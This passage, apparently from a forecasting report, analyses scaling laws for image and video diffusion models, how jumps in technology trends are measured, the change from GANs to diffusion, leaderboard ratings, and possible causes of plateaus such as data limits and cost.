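where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of image tokens the model trains on. For a given C, doubling N means halving D. The ratio D/N, tokens per parameter, describes the split.

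Finding the best ratio of tokens to parameters by training a separate model for each ratio and size would take hundreds of runs. Chickering and colleagues avoided this by holding the learning rate constant, so that a model partway through a long run is about the same as one from a finished shorter run. They trained every model to 400 tokens per parameter, well past the ratio they expected to be best, and measured the loss along the way. At each ratio they fitted the law above to the losses of the different-sized models, then compared the fitted curves at equal compute.

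The best ratio was about 200 image tokens per parameter, ten times the usual 20 for language models. Nearly all variations of the method gave ratios between 183 and 202. The one exception, which used the much noisier raw training loss, gave 189 or 227.

A model overtrained on twice the optimal amount of data for its size had a loss less than 0.5% higher than the best model with the same compute. Undertraining raised the loss much more. This helps forecasters because companies often train a smaller model for longer to make it cheaper to run, and such a model should still end up close to the curve.

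The floor is much less certain than the best ratio. Fitted to all six models, the loss law is 1.37 × C^(−0.0371) + 0.387. Chickering and colleagues treat the smallest model, with 60 million parameters, as an outlier, and without it the law becomes 1.2 × C^(−0.0140) + 0.005. Leaving out that one model cuts the floor from about two thirds of the remaining loss to almost nothing. Both laws give a loss of about 0.60 at 10²² FLOPs, and they give 0.55 and 0.54 at 10²⁵. The choice between them hardly affects a forecast for the next few years, but the second law leaves much more room for improvement in the long run.

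A floor of 0.005 is hard to believe. The Abra networks predict the difference between the noise and the picture. When the input is a clean picture, it contains no information about the noise, so even the best prediction has an average squared error of 1. When the input is pure noise, the best prediction has an average squared error equal to the variance of the pictures. For inputs in between, the exact minimum is too hard to calculate, but it would have to be tiny nearly everywhere for the average to be 0.005.

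The study rescaled each model's training curve so that the start and end points matched, and the curves for the three smallest models then nearly coincided. The remaining gaps were no larger than the differences between runs of one model with different random seeds. A developer can therefore check early in a run whether a model is on the expected path.

### Why each metric asks for a different split

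Chickering and colleagues repeated the analysis with measures of the generated pictures, since users don't care about loss. They generated 50,000 pictures for each FID score and 25,000 for each of the other scores. They also tuned the guidance strength for every model, because larger models need less guidance.

Every measure followed a power law in compute, including FID, CLIPScore (how well a picture matches its prompt), KID and CMMD. KID compares the same Inception features as FID but doesn't assume they follow a normal distribution, and CMMD does something similar with CLIP features. The data weren't enough to estimate a floor for KID. A power law without a floor gave an exponent α of about 0.11, so ten times the compute lowers KID by about 22%.

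The best split between model size and data varied a lot by measure. The table includes KDD and DMMD, two distances that use features from DINOv2, Meta's image network.

| Measure | Network that supplies the features | Best image tokens per parameter | Change in that ratio with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDD | DINOv2 | 121 | −13% |
| DMMD | DINOv2 | 133 | −26% |
| CLIPScore | CLIP | 153 | −11% |
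| FID | Inception | 182 | +32% |
| KID | Inception | 257 | +32% |
| CMMD | CLIP | 294 | −28% |
| Loss | none | about 200 | about 0 |

For example, training with 10²² FLOPs gives the best CLIPScore at about 3.3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, and the best CMMD at 2.4 billion parameters and 700 billion tokens.

The reason is easier to see in a formula that splits a model's faults into two kinds:

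score = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The first fraction is the penalty for a model that is too small, the second is the penalty for too little training data, and E is the minimum loss. With compute C = 6ND, the model size that minimises the loss grows as C^(b/(a+b)). If a and b are equal, model size and data should grow at the same rate. If the penalty for too little data shrinks more slowly (b is smaller than a), data should grow faster than model size.

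Each measure gives different weight to the faults caused by too little data and by too small a model. For FID and KID, the data penalty seems to shrink more slowly, so the best model size grows only as C^0.44, compared with C^0.57 for CMMD. In the table, as compute grows, the best balance shifts toward more data for both measures that use Inception features and toward larger models for all those that use CLIP or DINOv2 features. The difference may therefore come from what each network detects in an image, but the study doesn't test that.

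Chickering and colleagues conclude that no single metric can define the best use of compute, just as none can define visual quality, and they want more research on which metrics agree with human preferences. The choice of metric also complicates forecasting, because a model family tuned for FID will be slightly off the best possible curve for CLIPScore. If the developer tunes the next generation for something else, the trend on either measure will fluctuate even though the underlying law is stable.

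### Video, and where the studies disagree

Scaling laws for video describe only the loss. In *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (2024), Yin, Zhao and colleagues say they chose loss as their measure because video generation lacks a standard quality metric. The team included researchers at Kuaishou, which makes the Kling video models. Their clips had only 17 frames of 256 by 256 pixels, according to the supplement to the 2025 conference version.

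They fitted their law to models of 17 to 260 million parameters and tested it on two larger ones. The predicted loss was off by 0.03% for a model with 1.07 billion parameters and by 0.15% for one with 720 million, which used about 100 times as much compute as the largest budget in the fit. These percentages understate the error because they are measured against the whole loss, including a fitted floor of 0.486 that more compute cannot reduce. Even so, the errors are far smaller than those of cost forecasts.

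The second video study comes from Adobe. Ge, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chimera*, trained models with 55 million to 4 billion active parameters on images and on five-second clips. Their fitted laws have the two-penalty form above:

image loss = 0.126 + 5.28/N^0.315 + 33.8/D^0.336

video loss = 0.124 + 8.07/N^0.330 + 145.2/D^0.394

For images, the best model size grows as C^0.52, since 0.336/(0.315 + 0.336) = 0.52. For video, the same calculation gives C^0.54. Ge and colleagues suggest that video needs relatively larger models because the network must also learn how objects and cameras move between frames.

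| Study | Medium | Training compute in FLOPs | Best model size grows as | Fitted floor of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Images | 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ | C^0.57 | none |
| Chickering and colleagues | Images | 10¹⁹ to 10²² | C^0.50 | 0.005 or 0.387 |
| Ge and colleagues | Images | 9 × 10¹⁶ to 2 × 10²¹ | C^0.48 to C^0.52 | 0.126 |
| Yin and colleagues | Video | 3 × 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ | C^0.41 | 0.486 |
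| Ge and colleagues | Video | 2 × 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ | C^0.53 to C^0.56 | 0.124 |

The two newest image studies both find that model size and data should grow together, despite very different network designs. Chickering and colleagues say the older law of Liang and colleagues would leave large models badly undertrained. With 1,000 times the compute, the older law makes the model 51 times larger, while the newer law makes it about 31 times larger.

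One likely cause is the learning rate, the size of the adjustments a network makes during training. Liang and colleagues used the same rate for every model. Yin and colleagues tuned both the rate and the number of clips per training step for each model size. They found that fixed settings make the best model look larger than it is. Both newer image studies also adjusted the learning rate to model size.

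That doesn't settle the disagreement about video, because both video studies took care over the learning rate and still disagreed. The earlier study concluded that data should grow faster than the model, and Ge and colleagues concluded the opposite. Ge and colleagues used much more compute, and their results favoured larger models mainly at their largest budgets, so the earlier study may have used too little compute to detect the effect. But their 80% interval for the video exponent runs from 0.47 to 0.80, and they claim only that the model should grow faster than data, not by how much.

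This matters less than it seems for a forecast of quality, because the loss changes little near the best split. It matters much more to a developer planning a very expensive training run. The floors matter for both, but the table isn't enough to determine them. The studies compress pictures and weight noise levels differently, so a loss of 0.4 in one isn't equivalent to 0.4 in another.

### From compute to a date

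A scaling law has no dates in it. To forecast, say, the FID of the best model in 2029, a forecaster has to build a chain:

1. Estimate how much compute developers will use for training in 2029.
2. Multiply by the expected gains in efficiency, which make each operation count for more.
3. Check that there will be enough suitable pictures or clips.
4. Use the scaling law to turn compute into a score.
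5. Allow for the training that developers do after the main run.
6. Work out what the score means to a person looking at the picture.

The fourth step has the best evidence. Researchers have twice predicted a result at 100 to 250 times the compute used in their fits, and then confirmed it.

**Future compute** is harder to forecast, because developers of the highest-rated models rarely publish their figures and the known ones don't form a clean trend. Li and colleagues note that Peebles and Xie's 2022 model trained for 7 million steps, or about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The first Stable Diffusion, from the same year, took about 150,000 hours of Nvidia A100 chip time, according to its model card. That is perhaps 5 × 10²² FLOPs if each chip did 100 trillion useful operations a second. Ge and colleagues cite 12,400 days of chip time on the newer H100 for Z-Image-Turbo, an image model from late 2025, or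 about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs at 300 trillion operations a second.

Compute grew about 8-fold a year starting from Peebles and Xie's model, but only about 1.7-fold starting from Stable Diffusion. The slower rate is probably the fairer comparison because Stable Diffusion was widely used, while Peebles and Xie's was a research model, but two points are a poor basis for any trend. Video models are much larger. Yin and colleagues mention that Meta's Movie Gen trained on 6,144 H100s, and a month on that many chips would come to about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

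**Efficiency** has improved quickly in at least one comparison. Ge and colleagues report that their system needed 7.3 times less compute to reach the same loss as the design of Wan 2.1, a video model that Alibaba had released 17 months earlier. That is about a 4-fold improvement a year if the two designs represent the state of the art at their dates. This assumption is generous, since the developers of the new design ran the comparison. Efficiency gains can also change the slope of the scaling law. When Liang and colleagues changed how the network receives the prompt, ten times the compute lowered the loss by 8.5% instead of 6.1%.

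The table shows how much the three-year forecast varies with these uncertainties. It gives the future score as a share of today's, using the exponent of 0.234 that Liang and colleagues found for FID. The last column assumes, for illustration only, that the floor is a third of today's score.

| Growth in compute per year | Gain in efficiency per year | Effective compute after three years | Score with no floor | Score with a floor |
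|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | none | 5 times | 69% | 79% |
| 1.7-fold | 4-fold | 310 times | 26% | 51% |
| 8-fold | none | 510 times | 23% | 49% |
| 8-fold | 4-fold | 33,000 times | 9% | 39% |

Every row uses the same law, but the forecasts range from a modest improvement to a score less than a tenth of today's. The last row also goes far beyond the 250-fold extrapolation that researchers have tested. Under this law the score changes slowly as compute grows, so only a very large error in the growth of compute would change the forecast much. The plausible growth rates do differ by that much.

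A shortage of training data could slow progress. At 200 tokens per parameter, a run of 3 × 10²³ FLOPs needs a model of about 16 billion parameters and 3 billion pictures, and a run 100 times larger needs ten times as many pictures. Developers can reuse pictures to some extent. The largest Abra model was trained on its 100 million images almost eight times over, and Chickering and colleagues cite earlier work in which diffusion models tolerated repetition better than language models. They also conclude that compute limits high-resolution training more than data does, since larger pictures contain more tokens. Liang and colleagues warn, though, that their scaling law assumes plentiful data and may need correcting without it.

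Better data can also substitute for compute. Li and colleagues added machine-written captions to the same 250 million images and raised their question-based score from 0.810 to 0.835. On their compute curve, the same gain would take four to five times as much training. FID got slightly worse, from 17.9 to 18.9.

These laws don't cover **training after the main run**. After training a model on a huge general collection, developers usually refine it on a small set of especially good pictures or on people's choices between pictures. Chickering and colleagues deliberately left this stage out. Ge and colleagues use loss to measure the main run, and treat FID and prompt tests as measures of the later stage. If refinement improves every generation by the same amount, the slope of the trend stays the same. If developers are getting better at refinement, products will improve faster than the law suggests,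 and plotting product quality against compute will overestimate the effect of compute. Li and colleagues doubt that refinement can lift a weaker network past a stronger one trained on the same data, which is some reason to think that the main run still determines how models rank.

**The link to human judgement** has partial support. Liang and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which loss, FID and an automatic prompt test agreed well with people's preferences. Their own models' scores from two networks trained to imitate human choices also followed power laws. But such networks can give misleading scores. When Li and colleagues trained a model on unfiltered web images, its scores from one human-preference network and from CLIP both rose because the model had learned to fill its pictures with meme captions.

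Even a strong correlation between FID and voters' ratings isn't enough to convert one into the other. The model with the lower FID will probably win more votes, but the correlation doesn't show whether it will win 55% or 75% of them. A family like Abra would be good for measuring this, because its six models differ in little but size and training. Voters could compare their pictures blind to find how many rating points each tenfold increase in compute adds. For video, *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (2026) similarly compares models trained from scratch at different scales, but it measures ability instead of appearance. The models all have the same task, in which they have to keep track of things that the picture doesn't show.

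## Jumps and plateaus

Progress can jump ahead of a trend forecast, or fall behind it and stay there. The forecast errors for solar panels and memory chips already include some jumps and plateaus. Error bands based on those technologies will fit generated media only if its jumps and plateaus are no bigger or more frequent than theirs. Checking this takes some care, since people tend to call any impressive release a jump and any dull year a plateau.

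### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures a jump by how many years early it came. The method in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) is to ask how long the old trend would have needed to reach the new level, then subtract the time that actually passed:

size = (new level − old level) / old yearly rate − years since the old level

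In the group's example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

The size of a jump depends on the curve the analyst fits to the earlier trend. Suppose the longest AI video clip grew from 5 seconds to 10 and then 15 in successive years, and next year a model makes 30 seconds. If the trend is linear, the extra 15 seconds are three years of progress in one, a discontinuity of two years. If the trend is exponential, at about 73% a year, 30 seconds is only slightly above the expected 26, and the discontinuity is about three months.

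AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years of progress and large if it is worth more. It calls some discontinuities "robust", meaning the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point falls well outside any plausible continuation of it. The group acknowledges that this label is a judgement.

### Thirty-eight trends that people suspected of jumping

The group collected suspected jumps from its own knowledge, online searches and members of the public, to whom it offered a bounty, and then looked for historical data on each. It ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size, bridge spans, book production and chess programs. Of these trends, 20 had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more. There were 88 such discontinuities, from 63 separate events, and 39 of them were of more than a century.

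*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) identifies only ten events that produced large and robust discontinuities: an Egyptian pyramid, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, a German long-range gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, intercontinental missiles and a superconducting ceramic.

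AI Impacts went looking for jumps, and that alone can produce a sample in which about half the trends have one, even if jumps are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 trends ever jump. Because people remember dramatic events, they nominate 40% of the trends that jump (20) and 2% of the others (19). Jumps then appear in 51% of the 39 nominated trends, but in only 5% of all trends. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. The true rate could still be higher, because the group covered some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

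On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust discontinuity, but these discontinuities accounted for 14% of all the progress in the data.

Discontinuities were much more common in trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the height of a building or the size of a ship, than in trends that tracked something closer to how well a product did its job. The 16 feature trends account for 73 of the 88 discontinuities. The six trends closer to performance had two, neither equal to a century of progress at the earlier rate. If generated media behave similarly, pixel counts and clip lengths should jump more than preference ratings, though six trends are a small basis for that expectation.

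### Explosives and aeroplanes

Nuclear weapons are the most extreme modern case. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of it. According to Grace, this ratio rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, and then the first nuclear weapons raised it to about 4,500. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equaled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

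Those rounded figures show how much the assumed shape of the trend matters. If explosives doubled in strength every 500 years, going from 2 to 4,500 would take 11 more doublings, or about 5,600 years. If they gained a steady 0.0015 a year, it would take three million. The jump is enormous either way, but for the Great Eastern, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, the choice of trend changes the conclusion. It was some 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend, but warship sizes had been growing along a steeper, hyperbolic curve, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that.

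A sceptic can also object that these jumps were judged by the wrong measure. Nuclear weapons and the Great Eastern were both huge jumps in one respect, but neither was clearly a jump in value for money. Grace found no clear sign that nuclear weapons made a given amount of explosive power cheaper, and the Great Eastern never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The objection is fair, but the atomic bomb mattered for reasons other than cost, so a jump in a single feature can still have major consequences.

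The first non-stop Atlantic flight, in 1919, is more useful to a forecaster because its causes were visible beforehand. Passenger liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years. The aeroplane that made the crossing averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate in how quickly a military load could cross the ocean. The Wright brothers' 1903 machine could reach about 30 miles an hour, which would have put it only six years ahead of the ships if it could have flown that far. Planes then improved for sixteen years without affecting the record, because they couldn't yet fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed. Once they could, all of the gains in speed entered the record at once.

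Grace suggests that someone tracking rockets could have foreseen the similar jump from intercontinental missiles, because a rocket that flies far enough must also fly very fast. The general lesson is to plot a new technology's own trend, even while it is still too weak to compete.

Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should not assume that progress will continue from the new level at the old rate.

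Neither of the two AI trends in the collection had a jump of ten years. Chess programs' ratings rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, which made neural networks the standard tool for recognising images in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, though that trend is based on just two earlier years of contest results.

### From adversarial networks to diffusion

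Before diffusion, the leading image generators were mostly generative adversarial networks, or GANs. In a GAN, one network draws pictures while another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Most accounts of the field describe the change to diffusion as a leap. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs, provides a scale on which to check that, because researchers reported FID (the statistical distance from real photographs, lower being better) on it both before and after the change. These are the figures that each model's developers put forward for pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, except the first, which comes from the SAGAN paper:

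| Date | Model | Method | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | SN-GAN with projection | GAN | 27.6 |
| May 2018 | SAGAN | GAN | 18.7 |
| February 2019 | BigGAN | GAN | 7.4 |
| December 2019 | LOGAN | GAN | 3.36 |
| May 2021 | ADM | Diffusion | 2.97 |

Dhariwal and Nichol introduced the diffusion model ADM in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*. ADM did beat GANs, but only narrowly, with an FID of 2.97 against 3.36. GANs had cut FID about 3.1-fold a year from February 2018 to December 2019. At that rate, the improvement from 3.36 to 2.97 would have taken about six weeks, but it took 17 months. The discontinuity is therefore 0.1 − 1.4 = −1.3 years, which means that ADM arrived more than a year later than expected from the old trend.

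FID could understate some progress, because even a perfect model scores above zero. But even if that floor were as high as 2.5, an assumption that favors diffusion, the gain from the change to diffusion, measured as distance above the floor, equals about four months of GAN progress. That is far less than the 17 months the change took.

In February 2022, a GAN called StyleGAN-XL reached an FID of 2.30 on 256-by-256-pixel images, better than any diffusion model then published. Diffusion models regained the lead that December, when Peebles and Xie's diffusion transformer reached 2.27. The difference of 0.03 is about as much as FID typically changes when researchers retrain the same model with different random seeds.

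People probably remember a leap because diffusion models were much better at open-ended requests. GANs did well on narrow subjects, such as faces, or on fixed lists of categories, but were harder to train on everything at once. FID on 1,000 categories doesn't measure the ability to draw whatever a user types. Preference ratings come closer, but the series used earlier in this report begins with DALL·E 2, itself a diffusion model. Measuring the jump would require including the text-to-image GANs of 2021 in the same blind votes as later models.

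### Two releases on one rating scale

In March 2025 OpenAI built image generation into the language model behind ChatGPT, which had previously passed written prompts to a separate image model, DALL·E 3. Use of image generation then surged. The autumn 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard is better evidence of whether quality also jumped, because the same voters rated old and new models together.

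On that scale, DALL·E 2 scores 542, DALL·E 3 scores 776 and GPT Image 1 scores 1010, so each step is 234 points. OpenAI announced the three models in April 2022, September 2023 and March 2025, so the first step took 17 months and the second took 18. The discontinuity is therefore about minus one month, meaning that GPT Image 1 arrived about a month later than the earlier pace predicted. Counting from the dates when developers could buy access, it is minus five months. GPT Image 1 seemed startling, but within OpenAI's own series it came roughly on schedule.

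This calculation leaves out OpenAI's competitors, several of which had passed DALL·E 3 by 2024. A series that tracked the best model from any company would have more points and a different slope, and GPT Image 1's lead over its nearest rival would be smaller than 234 points. The discontinuity could then be slightly positive or more negative, but not close to ten years. At 165 points a year, a ten-year jump would require a lead of more than 1,650 points, and the older model would then win only about one vote in 13,000. A few careless voters would make such a lead impossible to measure. AI Impacts' thresholds suit slow trends, but in a field that moves this fast, a one-year jump can badly surprise people.

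The scale also leaves out what may have been the biggest change of 2025, because the leaderboard rates one picture per prompt. Image generators tied to language models can edit an existing picture and keep its details, so a user can revise a design over several turns "without it devolving into a mess", as Willison (2026) puts it in *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models*. Editing may be like the Atlantic flight, in that gradual improvement counted for little until the details survived enough turns to be useful. No published series rates editing by the models of 2022 and 2026 on one scale, so the size of the change in years is unknown.

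GPT Image 2 came out in April 2026 and took first place. In the autumn ratings, GPT Image 1 (April 2025) scored 1010 and Google's Nano Banana 2 (February 2026) scored 1124, which implies progress of about 137 points a year. GPT Image 2, released two months after Nano Banana 2, scored 1171. At the earlier rate, that 47-point gain would have taken about four months, so the discontinuity was about two months. The margins of error in the ratings allow anything from one month to three, and including strong models missing from this short list would change the estimate.

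In the June edition, GPT Image 2 led Nano Banana 2 by 84 points. The autumn rate is on a different scale, so dividing 84 by it, which gives a discontinuity of more than five months, isn't valid. The June figures given earlier don't include GPT Image 1, so they can't be used to calculate a comparable rate.

### A sudden change of speed in language models

The clearest recent break in an AI trend concerns text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the loss of OpenAI's language models before the later stages of their training. Loss measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model "I really like" and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate".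 A probability of 50% gives 0.69 and 25% gives 1.39. The loss is the average of these values over a whole text.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reanalysed the numbers in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It fitted two joined straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's code, and left out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

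In the nine months from February to November, the new slope lowers the loss by 0.117. The old slope would have taken 5.3 years to do that, so the models were about 4.6 years ahead of the old trend. If the new slope is four to ten times as steep as the old one, the lead is between 2 and 7 years. That is less than a moderate discontinuity in the historical collection, and it built up over several models, so the break is better described as a change of speed. A forecaster using only the data to 2025 would have missed it.

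The cause of the speedup is disputed. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years and then applied two years of saved-up research at once. If that is right, the slow and fast periods should be averaged together. Over the four years from GPT-3.5, the loss fell by about 0.047 a year, roughly twice the old rate and less than a third of the new one. A forecaster should then expect the pace to ease once OpenAI has used up the backlog. But if AI systems are speeding up the research, the fast rate could continue.

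The measurement may also explain part of the break. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this.

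Two indices that combine many test results don't show the same break in early 2026, and Anthropic's own loss sped up less clearly, according to Techkoll. The earlier acceleration, around the arrival of "reasoning" models in 2024, was uneven too. Epoch AI found no sign of it in one of its four measures, an index based on a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

A kink in the trend of the best model's performance can also come from a change in which company leads. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that progress in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models sped up about twofold once at each company, at different times. Each company then led the field for a while, so the overall trend seems to have accelerated twice, although each company's accelerated only once. The lead among image models changes just as often, so the trend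 in the best rating probably has similar kinks.

### A full scale or a slower technology

A flat line on a graph of quality has at least two possible causes. Models may have reached the top score on the measure, as on a spelling test once they spell everything correctly, or the technology may be improving more slowly. Giving the same models a harder test distinguishes the two. If the newer models still do clearly better, the old measure had reached its limit.

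Tests of whether people can tell AI-generated photographs from real ones are probably close to their limit. In Epoch AI's surveys, people spotted pictures from recent models barely more often than they would have by guessing, so the detection rate can hardly fall further. Models can still improve a lot on tests of correct dance steps or exact object positions.

The language-model data include a flat line that neither explanation fits. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly differed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. The loss still had room to fall, because it has dropped a good deal since then, and the models were still improving. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two models from that period, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage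 of training in which the developer rewards successful answers. Developers had moved their effort to this stage. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss doesn't depend on it at all.

The same could easily happen with images. Developers might stop enlarging the main training run and instead improve their models by fine-tuning them on human preferences. FID or loss would then stop improving while users saw steady gains, and anyone tracking only those metrics would report a plateau.

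Preference ratings may show the start of a slowdown. On the autumn scale, OpenAI's best models gained about 140 points a year from GPT Image 1 to GPT Image 1.5 and nearly 200 a year from there to GPT Image 2. They then gained only 24 points in the five months to GPT Image 2.5, or 58 a year. The margins of error put that annual rate between about 26 and 89, so the slower pace is probably real. A ceiling in the scale is a less likely explanation, because Artificial Analysis retires prompts on which the stronger model no longer wins. But OpenAI emphasised shorter waiting times in GPT Image 2.5, and one slow step after four fast ones is common in noisy series, so a forecaster should wait for more releases before changing the slope.

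### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

Many technologies follow an S-curve, in which growth is slow in absolute terms at first, then fast, then slow again as it approaches a limit. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the limit, k sets the speed and t₀ is the date at which y reaches half of L. Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and the formula becomes exponential growth, y ≈ L × e^(k(t − t₀)). The percentage by which the S-curve falls below that exponential is exactly the percentage of the limit already reached. At 1% of the limit the S-curve is 1% lower, and at half the limit it is 50% lower.

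In this example both curves start at 1% of the limit and initially double every year.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 24.4 |
| 6 | 64 | 39.3 |
| 7 | 128 | 56.4 |
| 8 | 256 | 72.1 |

The S-curve and the exponential would be easy to tell apart by year 5 with perfect data, though real series are noisy. If each year brings a random shock of about 30%, the typical accumulated deviation after five years is a factor of two, while the S-curve is only a quarter below the exponential. Even in year 7, when the S-curve is past its halfway point, the gap is only about one standard deviation of the accumulated noise. Yet the two curves' forecasts for year 8 differ by a factor of 3.6.

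It is hard to estimate an S-curve's limit from early data, because a curve with a limit of 1,000 looks almost the same in its first years as one with a limit of 100. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) repeats Pachocki's warning that nobody knows the lowest loss a language model can reach. The lowest loss for image models is just as uncertain, since dropping one small model from Luma AI's study moved the study's estimate from 0.387 to 0.005.

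A series of S-curves can also add up to steady growth. GANs improved very quickly on ImageNet in 2018 and 2019 and more slowly afterwards, and diffusion models then set new records. An analyst who fitted an S-curve to GANs alone might have predicted their slowdown correctly but missed the continued improvement in image generation.

### Data, generated pictures and cost

A shortage of pictures is the most common reason given for expecting a plateau. LAION-5B, a public collection from 2022, lists 5.85 billion captioned pictures. If each were used once, at 1,024 tokens, Luma AI's ratio of about 200 image tokens per parameter implies that the collection would support a training run of about 10²⁴ operations. That is about 3.6 times the estimate given earlier for a leading 2025 model, which seems a small margin.

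Developers can reuse pictures, however, and the largest model in the Luma study was trained on its collection almost eight times over. Under this ratio the supportable compute grows with the square of the data, so using every picture eight times raises the limit 64-fold, to about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. But most web pictures are too small, ugly or badly described to be worth using. If developers keep only one in ten, the limit drops a hundredfold, to about 7 × 10²³, barely twice the 2025 figure. The limit therefore depends on the share of pictures that survive filtering, which companies don't publish. Larger pictures help, since doubling the width and height gives four times as many tokens, though a model probably learns less from neighbouring tokens in one picture than from tokens in separate pictures.

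The shortage of training data has not yet led to a plateau for text. Villalobos and colleagues projected in *Will we run out of data?* that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. The loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code fell faster in 2026 than in any earlier year on record. Raschka takes the figures as confirmation that this stage of training has not levelled off. One company's result is limited evidence, but it counts against the view that the limit has already arrived.

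**Training on generated pictures** is a more recent worry. Future models will learn from a web that now contains many AI images, and errors might build up from one generation of models to the next. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad et al., 2023) found that image models trained on earlier models' output progressively lose quality or variety unless each generation also gets enough fresh real pictures.

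The main reply is that developers don't throw the real pictures away. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), worked out the difference for linear regression, a simple statistical model. If each generation trains only on the output of the one before, the error after n generations is n times the original. If each trains on everything so far, real and generated, the error is multiplied by

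1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations the first method gives 10 times the original error and the second gives 1.55 times. Their experiments with neural networks, including diffusion models, showed the same pattern. The accumulating case is much closer to practice, but it still involves some loss, and the mathematics assumes that real data remain in the mix.

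Generated data can also help. Li and colleagues improved their models with machine-written captions, and OpenAI used them for most of DALL·E 3's training captions. The ratings offer a rough check on the pessimistic view. Between GPT Image 1 in spring 2025 and GPT Image 2.5 in September 2026, while people made billions of AI pictures a week, the best rating in OpenAI's series rose by 185 points, enough for the newer model to win 74% of votes against the older one. Progress might have been faster with a cleaner web, but there is no way to test this.

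**Cost** is perhaps the most likely of the proposed causes to matter. With the exponent that Liang and colleagues measured, halving FID takes about 19 times the training compute. If compute grows 1.7-fold a year and nothing else improves, that takes more than five years. If efficiency also improves fourfold a year, it takes about a year and a half. If developers stop increasing their spending, efficiency alone would take a little over two years. The scaling law would hold in all three cases, but users used to yearly leaps might well call the five-year wait a plateau.

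Companies can also stop offering a type of model. Willison mentions that OpenAI has closed down Sora, its video generator. A trend line through OpenAI's video models would end there, while ByteDance and Google went on releasing theirs. A forecaster has to decide in advance whether to track one company's models or the best available model.

### Abilities that stall while the average rises

An average score can rise steadily even if one part of it doesn't improve. Suppose a test weights nine abilities equally, as the current Artificial Analysis prompts do. If eight of them improve by 9 points and the ninth stays the same, the average goes up by 8 points.

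In the dance test by The Markup and CalMatters, visible faults had become rarer since late 2024, but still no video showed the requested dance. A better-documented example of an apparent stall is image models' ability to put the right colour on the right object, which became the subject of a public bet.

Some plateaus end abruptly. For years, image models drew a half-full wine glass even when the prompt asked for one filled to the brim, presumably because almost every photograph of wine shows a half-full glass. Then OpenAI's 2025 model drew the full glass correctly. A forecaster tracking this ability would have seen only failures until then, with no trend from which to predict the success.

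Willison lists weaknesses that persist in current image models. Their images contain odd glitches visible on zooming in, and they draw letters as shapes, so their lettering lacks the consistency of a real font. The images are also flat, so a user can't select one element and move it. Larger training runs might remove the glitches, but they won't add layers, because the output format has none.

### Replacement by another method

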